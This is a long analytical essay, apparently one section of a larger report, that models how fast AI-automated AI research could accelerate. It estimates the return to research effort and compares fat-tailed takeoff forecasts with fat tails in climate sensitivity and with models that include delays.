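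Unlike luck, uncertainty about r can shrink during a takeoff. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish r = 1.386 from steady growth at r = 1, with a 5% chance of error either way. They generously assumed that the observer sees every improvement and already knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two months.

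In the slow tail, r is much closer to one, so the acceleration is harder to detect. If β(r − 1) is a tenth of its value in the earlier example and each improvement is 1%, the same formula implies that detection takes about 600 improvements, or almost three years. The whole wait in that case is about fourteen years, so an observer would still notice the acceleration early. The infinite mean therefore describes a forecast made before the takeoff starts, and a few years of good data on software efficiency could remove much of the slow tail.

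### Two waits without a fat tail

The slow tail also depends on holding computing power exactly fixed. If it grows at rate n instead, extra chips keep speeding up research even when r is barely above one, and the wait becomes

T = ln(1 + λn / (β(r − 1)g)) / (λn)

The distance to the critical value now appears inside a logarithm, so a very small distance no longer causes a very long wait. If the computing power available for research grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, the singularity at r = 1.01 arrives after about 41 months instead of 54 years. With the example prior, the same growth reduces the median wait given an r above one from 17 to 9 months, and the chance of waiting more than five years from 15% to about 0.2%.

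So the infinite mean holds for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with hardware fixed. It is a poor guide to how long AI progress would take to accelerate while the world keeps building data centres, but it would become relevant if chip production stalled.

People are also more likely to care when AI reaches some particular level than when the equation breaks down. For software to become y times as efficient with fixed hardware takes

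(1 − y^(−β(r−1))) / (β(r − 1)g)

This formula also divides by the distance to the critical value, but its numerator also reaches zero at r = 1, and the ratio passes smoothly through ln(y)/g, which is 45 months for a thousandfold gain. At r = 1.01, where the singularity is 54 years away, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in less than four years.

Under the whole prior, including values of r below one, the median wait for a thousandfold gain is 22 months. The chance of waiting more than five years is 18%, falling to 6% for ten years, 1.3% for twenty and 0.13% for forty. Each time the wait doubles, the probability falls by a larger factor, as it does in a thin tail. The wait has a finite maximum, so its mean is also finite.

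### Growth at a fixed date

Policymakers often need to know how fast AI will be advancing on a given date, such as a year after full automation. With hardware fixed, the reciprocal 1/G has by then fallen from 1/g to 1/g − β(r − 1)t, so the growth rate is

G(t) = g / (1 − β(r − 1)gt)

This has the form of the gain formula, 1/(1 − f), with β(r − 1)gt in place of f. When r is above one, β(r − 1)gt equals t/T, the fraction of the time to the singularity that has passed. Growth is twice its starting rate halfway to the singularity and ten times its starting rate 90% of the way there. When r is below one, β(r − 1)gt is negative and growth is slower than at the start.

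The fat tail is back on the fast side, but it no longer comes from values of r close to one. The denominator reaches zero at

r = 1 + 1/(βgt)

which is the value of r whose singularity arrives exactly at time t. After 12 months the threshold is 1.54. It was higher earlier, because only a very large r could have caused a singularity so soon, and it approaches one as time passes. The table applies the example prior to different dates. Each percentage includes the cases in the columns to its right.

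| Months since full automation | Threshold for r | Growth at least doubled | Growth at least tenfold | Singularity already passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.14 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 2.07 | 25% | 7% | 5% |
| 12 | 1.54 | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| 24 | 1.27 | 60% | 49% | 47% |
| 60 | 1.11 | 69% | 64% | 63% |

In the model, the chance that the singularity happens within a year is 25%. The matching figure in Roe and Baker's climate example, the chance that f is at least one, is 0.4%. That figure does not depend on a date, because climate sensitivity describes an equilibrium. The AI figure rises over time towards 74%, the probability that r exceeds one.

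In the remaining 75% of cases, the growth rate after a year is finite and has a fat tail with an index of one. The chance that it is finite and more than x times its starting rate is approximately 0.34/x, or 3.6% for ten times and 0.34% for a hundred. The mean is infinite even in these cases alone. But this tail is small compared with the 25% of cases beyond the threshold, where the equation gives no finite growth rate, so those cases account for most of the chance of extremely fast growth.

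That makes the treatment of those cases much more important than in the climate example. The chance that growth is at least tenfold after a year is 28% if an analyst counts them as very fast growth, but 5% if the analyst discards them and rescales the rest, as Roe and Baker could safely do. Discarding them is hard to defend here, because they have the strongest feedback, and growth in them would have risen steeply before anything stopped it. Counting them as "at least tenfold" is more reasonable, provided the limits missing from the model take effect only after growth has become that fast. The model does not determine how fast growth would then be, so an average growth rate for that date would have little meaning.

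### How far software has come

The same solution gives the level of software efficiency at time t. Relative to its starting value, it is

A(t)/A(0) = (1 − β(r − 1)gt)^(−1/(β(r−1)))

Near the threshold, β(r − 1) is close to 1/(gt), so efficiency scales as the distance to the threshold raised to the power −gt. With k = 0, the (k + 1)/γ rule gives efficiency a tail index of 1/(gt). At 12 months the index is 0.54, so efficiency has a fatter tail than the growth rate or climate sensitivity. The index falls over time and reaches one at about 6.5 months. Excluding cases where the singularity has already passed, average efficiency is finite before then and infinite afterward.

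Suppose we count doublings of efficiency instead, which means taking its logarithm. This changes the shape of the tail but not the events or their probabilities. The table shows the chance of passing each level within 12 months without reaching the singularity.

| Efficiency, relative to the start | Number of doublings | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 5 | 9.4% |
| about 1,000 times | 10 | 0.9% |
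| about 1 million times | 20 | 0.02% |
| about 1 trillion times | 40 | 1 in 10 million |

Far out in the tail, each further doubling of efficiency cuts the probability of reaching that level by about 31%. Efficiency therefore has a power-law tail, which is fat. The probability falls exponentially with the number of doublings, so the distribution of doublings has a thin tail and a finite mean. Two forecasters who agree about the chance of every event would still disagree about whether the forecast has a fat tail if one reports efficiency and the other reports its logarithm.

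Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and the problem is worse for AI as a whole. Chan and colleagues admit it is unclear how a single number for software quality should weigh doing the same tasks more cheaply against doing tasks that earlier systems could not do.

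Taking logarithms does not remove the 25% chance that the singularity has already passed because, as Ord points out, if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Only a measure with an upper limit avoids becoming infinite. Ord compares the average time a system works between failures with the percentage of answers it gets right. As the time between failures goes to infinity, the percentage rises only to 100, so it cannot have a fat tail under any distribution of r.

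Taking the logarithm of efficiency also leaves the fat tail in the growth rate, G, because G is already the rate at which that logarithm rises. Extreme growth can add few doublings because it lasts only a short time before the singularity. If the singularity comes a year after full automation, growth reaches a hundred times its starting rate when 1% of the year is left, or about three and a half days. By then, efficiency has doubled only about 12 times.

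## How near is AI research to the critical value?

How fat the tails of a takeoff forecast are depends on how much probability lies close to r = 1. Li and colleagues took their distribution from an interval for a single area of AI research. Published central estimates of r for AI and similar software range from about 0.8 to 4, and two estimates for the same kind of system can differ by a factor of two.

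Most estimates of r use the historical ratio of growth rates described earlier, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5.

Both growth rates are hard to measure. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so analysts count papers, authors, employees or test runs. They mostly measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance. But the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run a trained system. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on the two measures.

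### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much each update raises the program's rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) converts those gains into equivalent reductions in computing time and uses the number of tests to measure research effort. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, the true value has about a one in eight chance of being above one.

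In four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimates were above one. But the researchers had only one average growth rate for each field, so they could not check whether the equation fitted. Epoch AI gave most weight to chess and did not think the data were strong evidence for a singularity driven by software alone.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in March 2025, first estimated r at roughly 1 to 4. They started from a median of 1.4 for computer vision and made two adjustments by rough judgement. They allowed up to a doubling for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better prompting, and up to another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a takeoff with fixed hardware, because past software progress had happened while computing power was growing quickly.

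Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from publication records in three fields. Chan and colleagues, who use these estimates in their forecast, report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

Only the interval for language models lies wholly above one, and it depends on measuring effort by publications. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year, and its spending on computing power, which had grown about 3.7-fold. When the two are weighted by their shares of the research budget, roughly one third and two thirds, effort grows 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold, so r is 0.96, about half the central value of 1.89 for language models using publications.

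The publication data also provide little information about λ and β separately. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. This λ implies that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6-fold, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. The separate values affect the expected wait for a singularity. If r stays at 1.386 but λ is 0.6, β has to be 0.43, and the wait with fixed hardware increases from 17 months to 39.

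### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill had limited confidence in their own estimates. Counting only papers on language processing leaves out work that language models borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connection, a standard component that came largely from computer vision. Counting only the leading companies leaves out universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

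They argued that researchers should run experiments, because more statistical analysis of the same records would not settle the question. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much progress they make. It could test whether algorithms discovered on small systems still work on large ones. It could also hold the algorithms fixed while changing the training data, to learn how much apparent software progress comes from better data.

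Testing an idea at the scale of the largest systems takes as much computing power as building one, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as using AI agents in place of human teams, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be subjective, but they would address the question more directly than a count of papers does.

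### Two calibrations from 2026

Tadepalli calibrated both returns in his model, efficiency and capability. For efficiency, he averaged four estimates. He gave half the weight to a study of how fast the price of running openly available models fell for a fixed score on a science test, excluding the effect of better hardware, and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold gain per year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.36-fold a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

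Capability returns depend on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do is shrinking. There is no public list of which tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with 50% success. It had doubled every 131 days since 2023. To estimate how much research time goes into tasks of each length, he used tasks that METR had timed people doing. The share of hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T to the power −1.31, another fat tail, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After attributing a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software, he got capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

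This second estimate rests on very little data. Only 15 of the timed tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards instead lowers the power from 1.31 to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. Both returns exceeded one, as an explosion requires, in 49% of the combinations. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The smaller of the two returns had a median of 0.99 and was the efficiency return in 80% of the combinations.

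Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the feedback is now. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On past trends, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is one. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research productivity, which requires each point to raise productivity by about 15%.

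One estimate of the present figure uses the 16 points gained since February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of just under 0.6, compared with a critical value of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point and a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.3. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI help was improving rapidly. If productivity had reached only 1.1 times its starting level after the first 8 points and 4 times after 16, then over the last 8 points it would have slightly more than doubled for every 4.5 points gained, enough to pass the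 threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the gain per point is rising, so an average of 9% does not show that the feedback is below the critical value today.

### Why the two answers differ

Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as automation continues, with the numbers of chips and human researchers held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better system speeds up research now, when people still do much of it. The feedback could therefore be weak today and still become strong enough to cause an explosion in progress later.

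In the model that Chan and colleagues use, once AI does all the research, 1% more software efficiency supplies 1% more research effort, and the strength of the loop equals r. With the fourfold productivity figure, 1% more efficiency currently supplies a little under 0.6% more effort. As AI does more of the work, that figure should rise towards 1% and the loop should strengthen towards r. If r is 0.9, the loop stays below the critical value even after full automation. If r is 1.5, it passes the critical value when 1% more efficiency supplies about 0.67% more effort, which could happen well before full automation.

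### How one growth rate changes both answers

The weakest input to both calibrations is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage of training, and the last column uses threefold growth in research effort.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r if effort grows 2.36-fold a year | r if effort grows threefold a year | Productivity gain required per point |
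|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining of small systems | 0.47 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining of the largest systems | 1.07 | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.28 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.46 | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.68 | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold of 15% falls to 7%, and the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated is already above it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, AI research is far below the critical value. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning his other five inputs together would remove 24%.

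One of his four sources gives a much lower figure than any in the table. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the system contributed a factor of 2,700, and the remaining 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Counting only the 2.6-fold gain would put r at about 0.1.

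This is probably too pessimistic, even for a takeoff with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large systems because their computers kept getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other improvements. Nobody knows how many they would find, though, so past growth in efficiency probably overstates r when hardware is fixed.

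The ratio also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate, which may no longer be true. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. When growth is speeding up, the Jones equation gives

r = (growth rate of A + rate at which that growth rate rises / β) / growth rate of research effort

so the simple ratio is too low. Staff counts cause the opposite error, because they leave out the research that AI now does.

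Both errors could be large. Tadepalli's figures give an r of 1.07 when β is one. If the growth rate of efficiency doubles over a year because AI has doubled what each researcher produces, correcting only for the faster growth raises r to 1.87, while correcting only for the extra effort lowers it to 0.59. Correcting for both gives 1.04, so the errors nearly cancel in this example, but nobody outside the companies has good measurements of both growth and effort for the same period.

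### What AI companies report

The companies publish some measures of automation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only part of research, and in August AI completed 26% of all research and development work with only high-level supervision.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This implies that AI adds much more research effort than it did when most estimates of r were made. But OpenAI did not disclose the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

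Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing what to research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of its human researchers. The models it released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

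Anthropic's 26% also allows a crude check on Tadepalli's capability returns. The share of work that AI did not complete in this way fell from 99% in March to 74% in August, and would halve in about a year at that pace. Tadepalli's time-horizon trend implies that the human-only share halves every 3.3 months. With the slower pace and his other inputs unchanged, his formula gives capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45. Five months is a short period, and the share of work that AI completed probably lags behind the share it could complete. But the check makes it less certain that efficiency is the bottleneck.

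METR's November estimate comes closest to measuring the combined effect of automation. It implies that AI help with code had made Anthropic's benchmark scores improve about 1.8 times as fast as before. If outside inputs grow steadily and the growth rate has time to settle, a loop strength of 0.44 would produce this speedup, since 1/(1 − 0.44) is about 1.8. Engineers' own reports give a somewhat higher loop strength of just under 0.6. Growth has probably not settled, and benchmark scores also depend on computing power, so the two figures agree only roughly. Both suggest that the feedback is already substantial but still below the critical value.

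All these figures describe the present loop. They do not reveal r, because rapid automation strengthens the loop whether r is 0.9 or 1.5.

### Would an acceleration last?

Even an r above one today would not guarantee a long acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume growth will keep accelerating while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude, and that defenders of these predictions have not justified this assumption. He gives the example of world population. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated its accelerating growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

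Thorstad gives several reasons why AI could follow the same course. Good ideas become harder to find, as in the chip industry, where research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process, so an algorithm that speeds up nine tenths of its work can run at most ten times as fast. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement in performance. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. He criticises Chalmers for relying on one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which shows at most that returns were high when computing began.

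Estimates of r already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which answers part of this objection. The chip industry shows that r can be high even when that difficulty is severe. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, which is just over four doublings, so r was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates for computing hardware, between 5 and 7. Chip research did not take off by itself, because chips could not do the research themselves, but diminishing returns alone would not have prevented a takeoff.

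The argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power is also weaker against recent models than against Chalmers. Estimates based on running costs measure how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, so they don't require a measure of intelligence. Thorstad could reply that more copies of a mediocre system will not produce great research. Tadepalli's model allows for this by treating which tasks AI can do as a separate condition.

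The objection that growth may not last is harder to answer. Forethought concedes that r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits. It sees no reason for those limits to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research, because humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible. This suggests there is room for improvement, but it doesn't suggest that r will stay above one as software improves.

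This problem is more serious for some forecasts than for others. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold acceleration takes about 8.5 doublings of software quality, a 360-fold improvement. Software has improved more than that since GPT-2, about 700-fold, though hardware was growing at the same time. A forecast that follows the equation all the way to a singularity has no such precedent. Thorstad is right to reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he goes too far in saying it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, since much of the evidence puts r near or above one.

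### Comparison with the evidence on climate

Climate scientists can estimate the climate's feedback factor in several largely independent ways, including from evidence of the last ice age. AI research has no equivalent set of methods. AI has never done all the research while computing power stayed fixed, and most estimates of r divide one uncertain growth rate by another, using data from the same few years.

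The top of the 90% range in recent climate assessments corresponds to a feedback factor between 0.70 and 0.79, which is below the critical value of one, while most intervals for r include one. The table compares the estimates' probability densities at one.

| Distribution | Density at one |
|---|---|
| Climate: bell curve fitted to Sherwood and colleagues | 0.00003 |
| Climate: heavier-tailed t distribution with the same 90% range | 0.01 |
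| Climate: Roe and Baker's example | 0.08 |
| AI research: Tadepalli's efficiency returns, as a log-normal | 0.9 |

The first two figures differ so much because the critical value is far from the centre of both curves. For r, the critical value is near the centre, where the shape of the curve matters much less. Bell-shaped, triangular and logistic curves with the same standard deviation differ by less than 15% in density at the centre.

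A mistake about where the distribution of r is centred would matter more. If the spread of Tadepalli's efficiency returns is right but the true centre is 0.5 or 2 instead of 1.07, the density at one falls from 0.9 to about 0.26 in either case, which is still three times the value in Roe and Baker's example. But the chance that r exceeds one is 6% if the centre is 0.5 and 94% if it is 2. The existing data therefore give much better support for a substantial probability near the critical value than for a prediction about which side of it AI research will be on.

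## How long do the extreme outcomes take to arrive?

Climate sensitivity measures warming after the climate has finished adjusting, which can take thousands of years. Until then, the oceans absorb part of the extra heat, and they do so for longer when sensitivity is higher. The temperatures in the fat tail would therefore be reached only in the distant future. In models of AI research, the most extreme outcomes arrive first, because stronger feedback produces faster growth sooner. The relevant delay in these models is the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI system.

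### A planet with one layer of ocean

Suppose the ocean is a single well-mixed layer, and that warming it by one degree takes H watts per square metre for a year. After a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, the planet gains ΔR watts per square metre more than it loses. As it warms it sheds more heat, until at the equilibrium warming S the books balance. The temperature T therefore obeys

H × dT/dt = ΔR × (1 − T/S)

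and the solution is

T(t) = S × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), with τ = H × S/ΔR

The adjustment time τ, which is how long the planet takes to get 63% of the way to equilibrium, is proportional to S. Strong feedbacks make the planet less effective at shedding heat, which both raises the final temperature and slows the approach to it.

For times much shorter than τ, the warming is close to ΔR × t/H. S cancels, so the feedback factor f has almost no influence on early warming. The planet has hardly warmed yet, so the feedbacks have little warming to amplify.

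As a crude example, if H is 100 and ΔR is 3.7 watts per square metre (a common estimate, slightly below the rounded 4 used so far), each degree of climate sensitivity adds 27 years to the adjustment time.

| Years after the doubling | Warming if S is 3.4 °C | Warming if S is 10 °C | Warming if f is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 °C | 0.36 °C | 0.37 °C |
| 50 | 1.4 °C | 1.7 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 100 | 2.3 °C | 3.1 °C | 3.7 °C |
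| 500 | 3.4 °C | 8.4 °C | 18.5 °C |

At f = 1 the planet sheds no extra heat, so the full 3.7 watts keep flowing into the ocean and the temperature rises by 0.037 °C a year indefinitely. Its climate sensitivity is infinite, but after a century it is only 1.4 °C warmer than a planet with a sensitivity of 3.4 °C.

Real oceans are slower still, because heat keeps spreading into deeper water. If it spreads by diffusion, the depth it reaches grows as the square root of time, and so does the amount of water that has to warm. Putting H ∝ √τ into τ ∝ H × S gives τ ∝ S². *Climate sensitivity: should the climate tail wag the policy dog?* (Roe and Bauman, 2013) illustrates this rule, which comes from 1985 work by James Hansen and colleagues. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5 °C takes 50 years to adjust, one with a sensitivity of 15 °C takes 5,000.

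### Warming at a given date

Baker and Roe (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, treated the ocean's uptake of heat as a temporary negative feedback. In the one-layer example at f = 1, the surface has warmed by 3.7 °C after a century and the ocean is taking up 3.7 watts. That is one watt per degree, or a feedback factor of about −0.32, which lowers the total from 1 to 0.68 and makes the gain about 3. The ocean's contribution fades as it warms, to about −0.03 after a thousand years, so the denominator of the gain (1 minus the total feedback factor) approaches zero but never reaches it.

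This makes the distribution of warming at a given date much narrower than the distribution of climate sensitivity. Putting Roe and Baker's example (a bell curve for f with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.13) through the one-layer ocean gives these 90% ranges:

| Time since the doubling | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4 °C | 1.2–1.7 °C |
| 100 years | 2.3 °C | 1.8–3.0 °C |
| 500 years | 3.4 °C | 2.1–7.7 °C |
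| Equilibrium | 3.4 °C | 2.1–8.8 °C |

Roe and Bauman repeated the calculation with a more realistic ocean model, in which a surface layer exchanges heat with deep water that slowly wells up. They cut off the bell curve for f at three standard deviations, which allows values up to 1.04. Even at f = 1.04, where the planet has no equilibrium, warming takes about 250 years to reach 6 °C. With the one-layer ocean, it would have reached almost 11 °C by then. The skewness of the warming distribution, a statistic that is zero for a symmetric curve, is 0.79 after 50 years and still below 2 after 1,000 years, though it is infinite at equilibrium.

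They concluded that warming at any finite date cannot have a fat tail in the strict sense, because no planet can reach an infinite temperature in a finite time. The conclusion holds for their model, but the reason is not quite sufficient. A quantity can be finite in every case and still have a fat tail, as the sizes of cities roughly do. The power law disappears because warming at a fixed date changes smoothly as f passes 1, instead of becoming infinite there. Above 1, warming grows exponentially with f. A bell curve for f falls quickly enough to outweigh that growth, but a heavier-tailed distribution such as Student's t would not. The tail would then continue until the model became physically impossible, for instance by having the planet gain heat faster than it absorbs sunlight.

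### What the delay means for climate policy

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy should perhaps be based mainly on the fat tail if very high temperatures were damaging enough. Roe and Bauman repeated his calculation with an ocean that warms slowly. They calculated the largest share of its consumption a society should give up to avoid the damage from a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. They tried one damage curve in which losses are 1% of consumption at 2 °C and rise gently, and another in which losses reach 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C. The answer was below 1% with both curves.

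That result depends as much on economic assumptions as on the oceans. The calculation assumes that the economy grows 2% a year regardless of warming, and it treats a loss to richer descendants as less serious than the same loss today. In the extreme case, warming cuts consumption after 250 years by more than half, from 141 times the present level to 66 times. At a discount rate of 6% a year, a loss at that date counts for about one three-millionth of an equal loss now. Someone who doubts that growth would continue through 6 °C of warming has little reason to accept the result.

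The second calculation is more relevant because it replaces a single overnight doubling of carbon dioxide with a business-as-usual path, in which the heating rises to about 8 watts per square metre by 2100. Median warming by then is 4 °C, with a range of about 3 to 8 °C at three standard deviations. Society should give up at most 0.3% of consumption under the gentle damage curve and about 40% under the steep one.

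Roe and Bauman argue that the 40% does not come from the fat tail, which has no time to develop by then. They are right about the power law, but the upper part of the range still matters a great deal. The median damage never exceeds about 10% of consumption, so the high-sensitivity cases must account for much of the rest. Strong heating can bring dangerous temperatures within a century, even though a single doubling of CO2 could not.

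The calculation also shows how easily a model can make extreme warming arrive too early. If sensitivity is high, aerosols must have offset much of the past heating, or the planet would already be warmer. A model makes high-sensitivity planets warm too fast if it gives every planet the same past heating and ignores the heat now flowing into the deep ocean. Under the steep damage curve, this error raised the answer from about 40% to about 80%. According to Roe and Bauman, none of the three economic models behind the US government's 2010 estimate of the social cost of carbon handled these effects properly. That estimate also used Roe and Baker's long-tailed distribution, so it included very high sensitivities and made the resulting warming arrive too early.

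### Why the AI equation can reach infinity

In the linear model, a planet with f above one warms without limit, but its temperature stays finite at every date. Each extra degree traps the same number of additional watts, so the rate of warming eventually rises in proportion to the warming. Warming then grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of around 560 years at f = 1.04 in the one-layer example.

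In AI research, the feedback acts on the growth rate. With r = 1.386, each doubling of software efficiency A takes 76% as long as the one before (3.9 months, then 3.0, then 2.3), so all of them fit into the 16.7 months before the singularity. A climate above its critical value therefore grows exponentially, as AI research does exactly at its critical value.

The difference comes from the equations and doesn't reflect a general rule about planets and software. If the climate feedback itself strengthens with warming, the rate of warming depends on the square of the temperature, and the climate equation can have a singularity too. With a starting f of 0.8 and the strongest such effect in the surveys discussed earlier (a = −0.06), the one-layer planet would reach infinite temperature after about 640 years. In both fields, some process that the equation omits must take over before the solution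 becomes infinite.

Delay is one process the growth equation omits. In the equation, each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, but in practice a laboratory has to test the improvement first and often train a new system around it.

### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. In his model, AI capability rises in steps, one at the end of each generation, and he proves that it has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

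- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time;
- the improvements add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, capability at that date is the sum of finitely many finite steps, which is finite. If infinitely many fit but their steps add up to a finite total, capability never passes that total. If infinitely many fit and their steps add up to infinity, capability passes every level before that date.

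Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 satisfies both. Suppose AI does the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but each one after that takes a full month. At the end of year four, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum prevents the singularity, but growth is still far faster than any industry has ever achieved.

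If generations cannot get shorter than some minimum length, capability stays finite at every date, however large the steps are. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, a rule that would produce a singularity in a continuous model. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. That is an enormous increase for 15 months, but capability is still finite, and it remains finite after every later generation. If generations instead shorten fast enough, capability can become infinite in a finite time even with small steps. Adding a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on would be enough, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit.

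The example also shows why a falling doubling time is weak evidence of an approaching singularity. In the last of those five generations, capability doubled almost 11 times in three months, or about once every eight days, even though the generation time had not changed. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The proposal is sensible because companies already know these figures and people can interpret them without agreeing on a measure of intelligence.

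Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software that manages its own prompts and tools within seconds, but this covers a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Ord thinks the most plausible sequence is that growth accelerates while automation shortens the generations, then settles into a steady exponential at a rate set by the shortest achievable generation. This doesn't reassure him, because even if AI only ran the human course of research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

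### A three-month delay

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by putting a delay into the Jones equation. The difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software, but the AI researchers run on software from D months ago:

growth rate of A(t) = constant × A(t − D)^λ × A(t)^(−β)

Writing B for A^β simplifies this to

dB/dt = constant × B(t − D)^r

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the start, so B can grow only by a finite amount. Each later period of D months depends on the one before it, so growth in that period is finite too. No value of r therefore gives a singularity. The result also holds in a version where improvements arrive at random times.

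When r is above one, growth eventually becomes extremely fast. Each delay raises B to roughly the power r, which multiplies the logarithm of A by r. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had already improved a thousandfold, then after another 6.4 months it would be a million times better than at the start, and after 6.4 more, a trillion times better.

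But reaching that pace takes years. The table shows the equation solved month by month, with software starting at 1 and unchanged over the previous three months. The last column shows steady growth for comparison.

| Months | r = 1.386, no delay | r = 1.386, three-month delay | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
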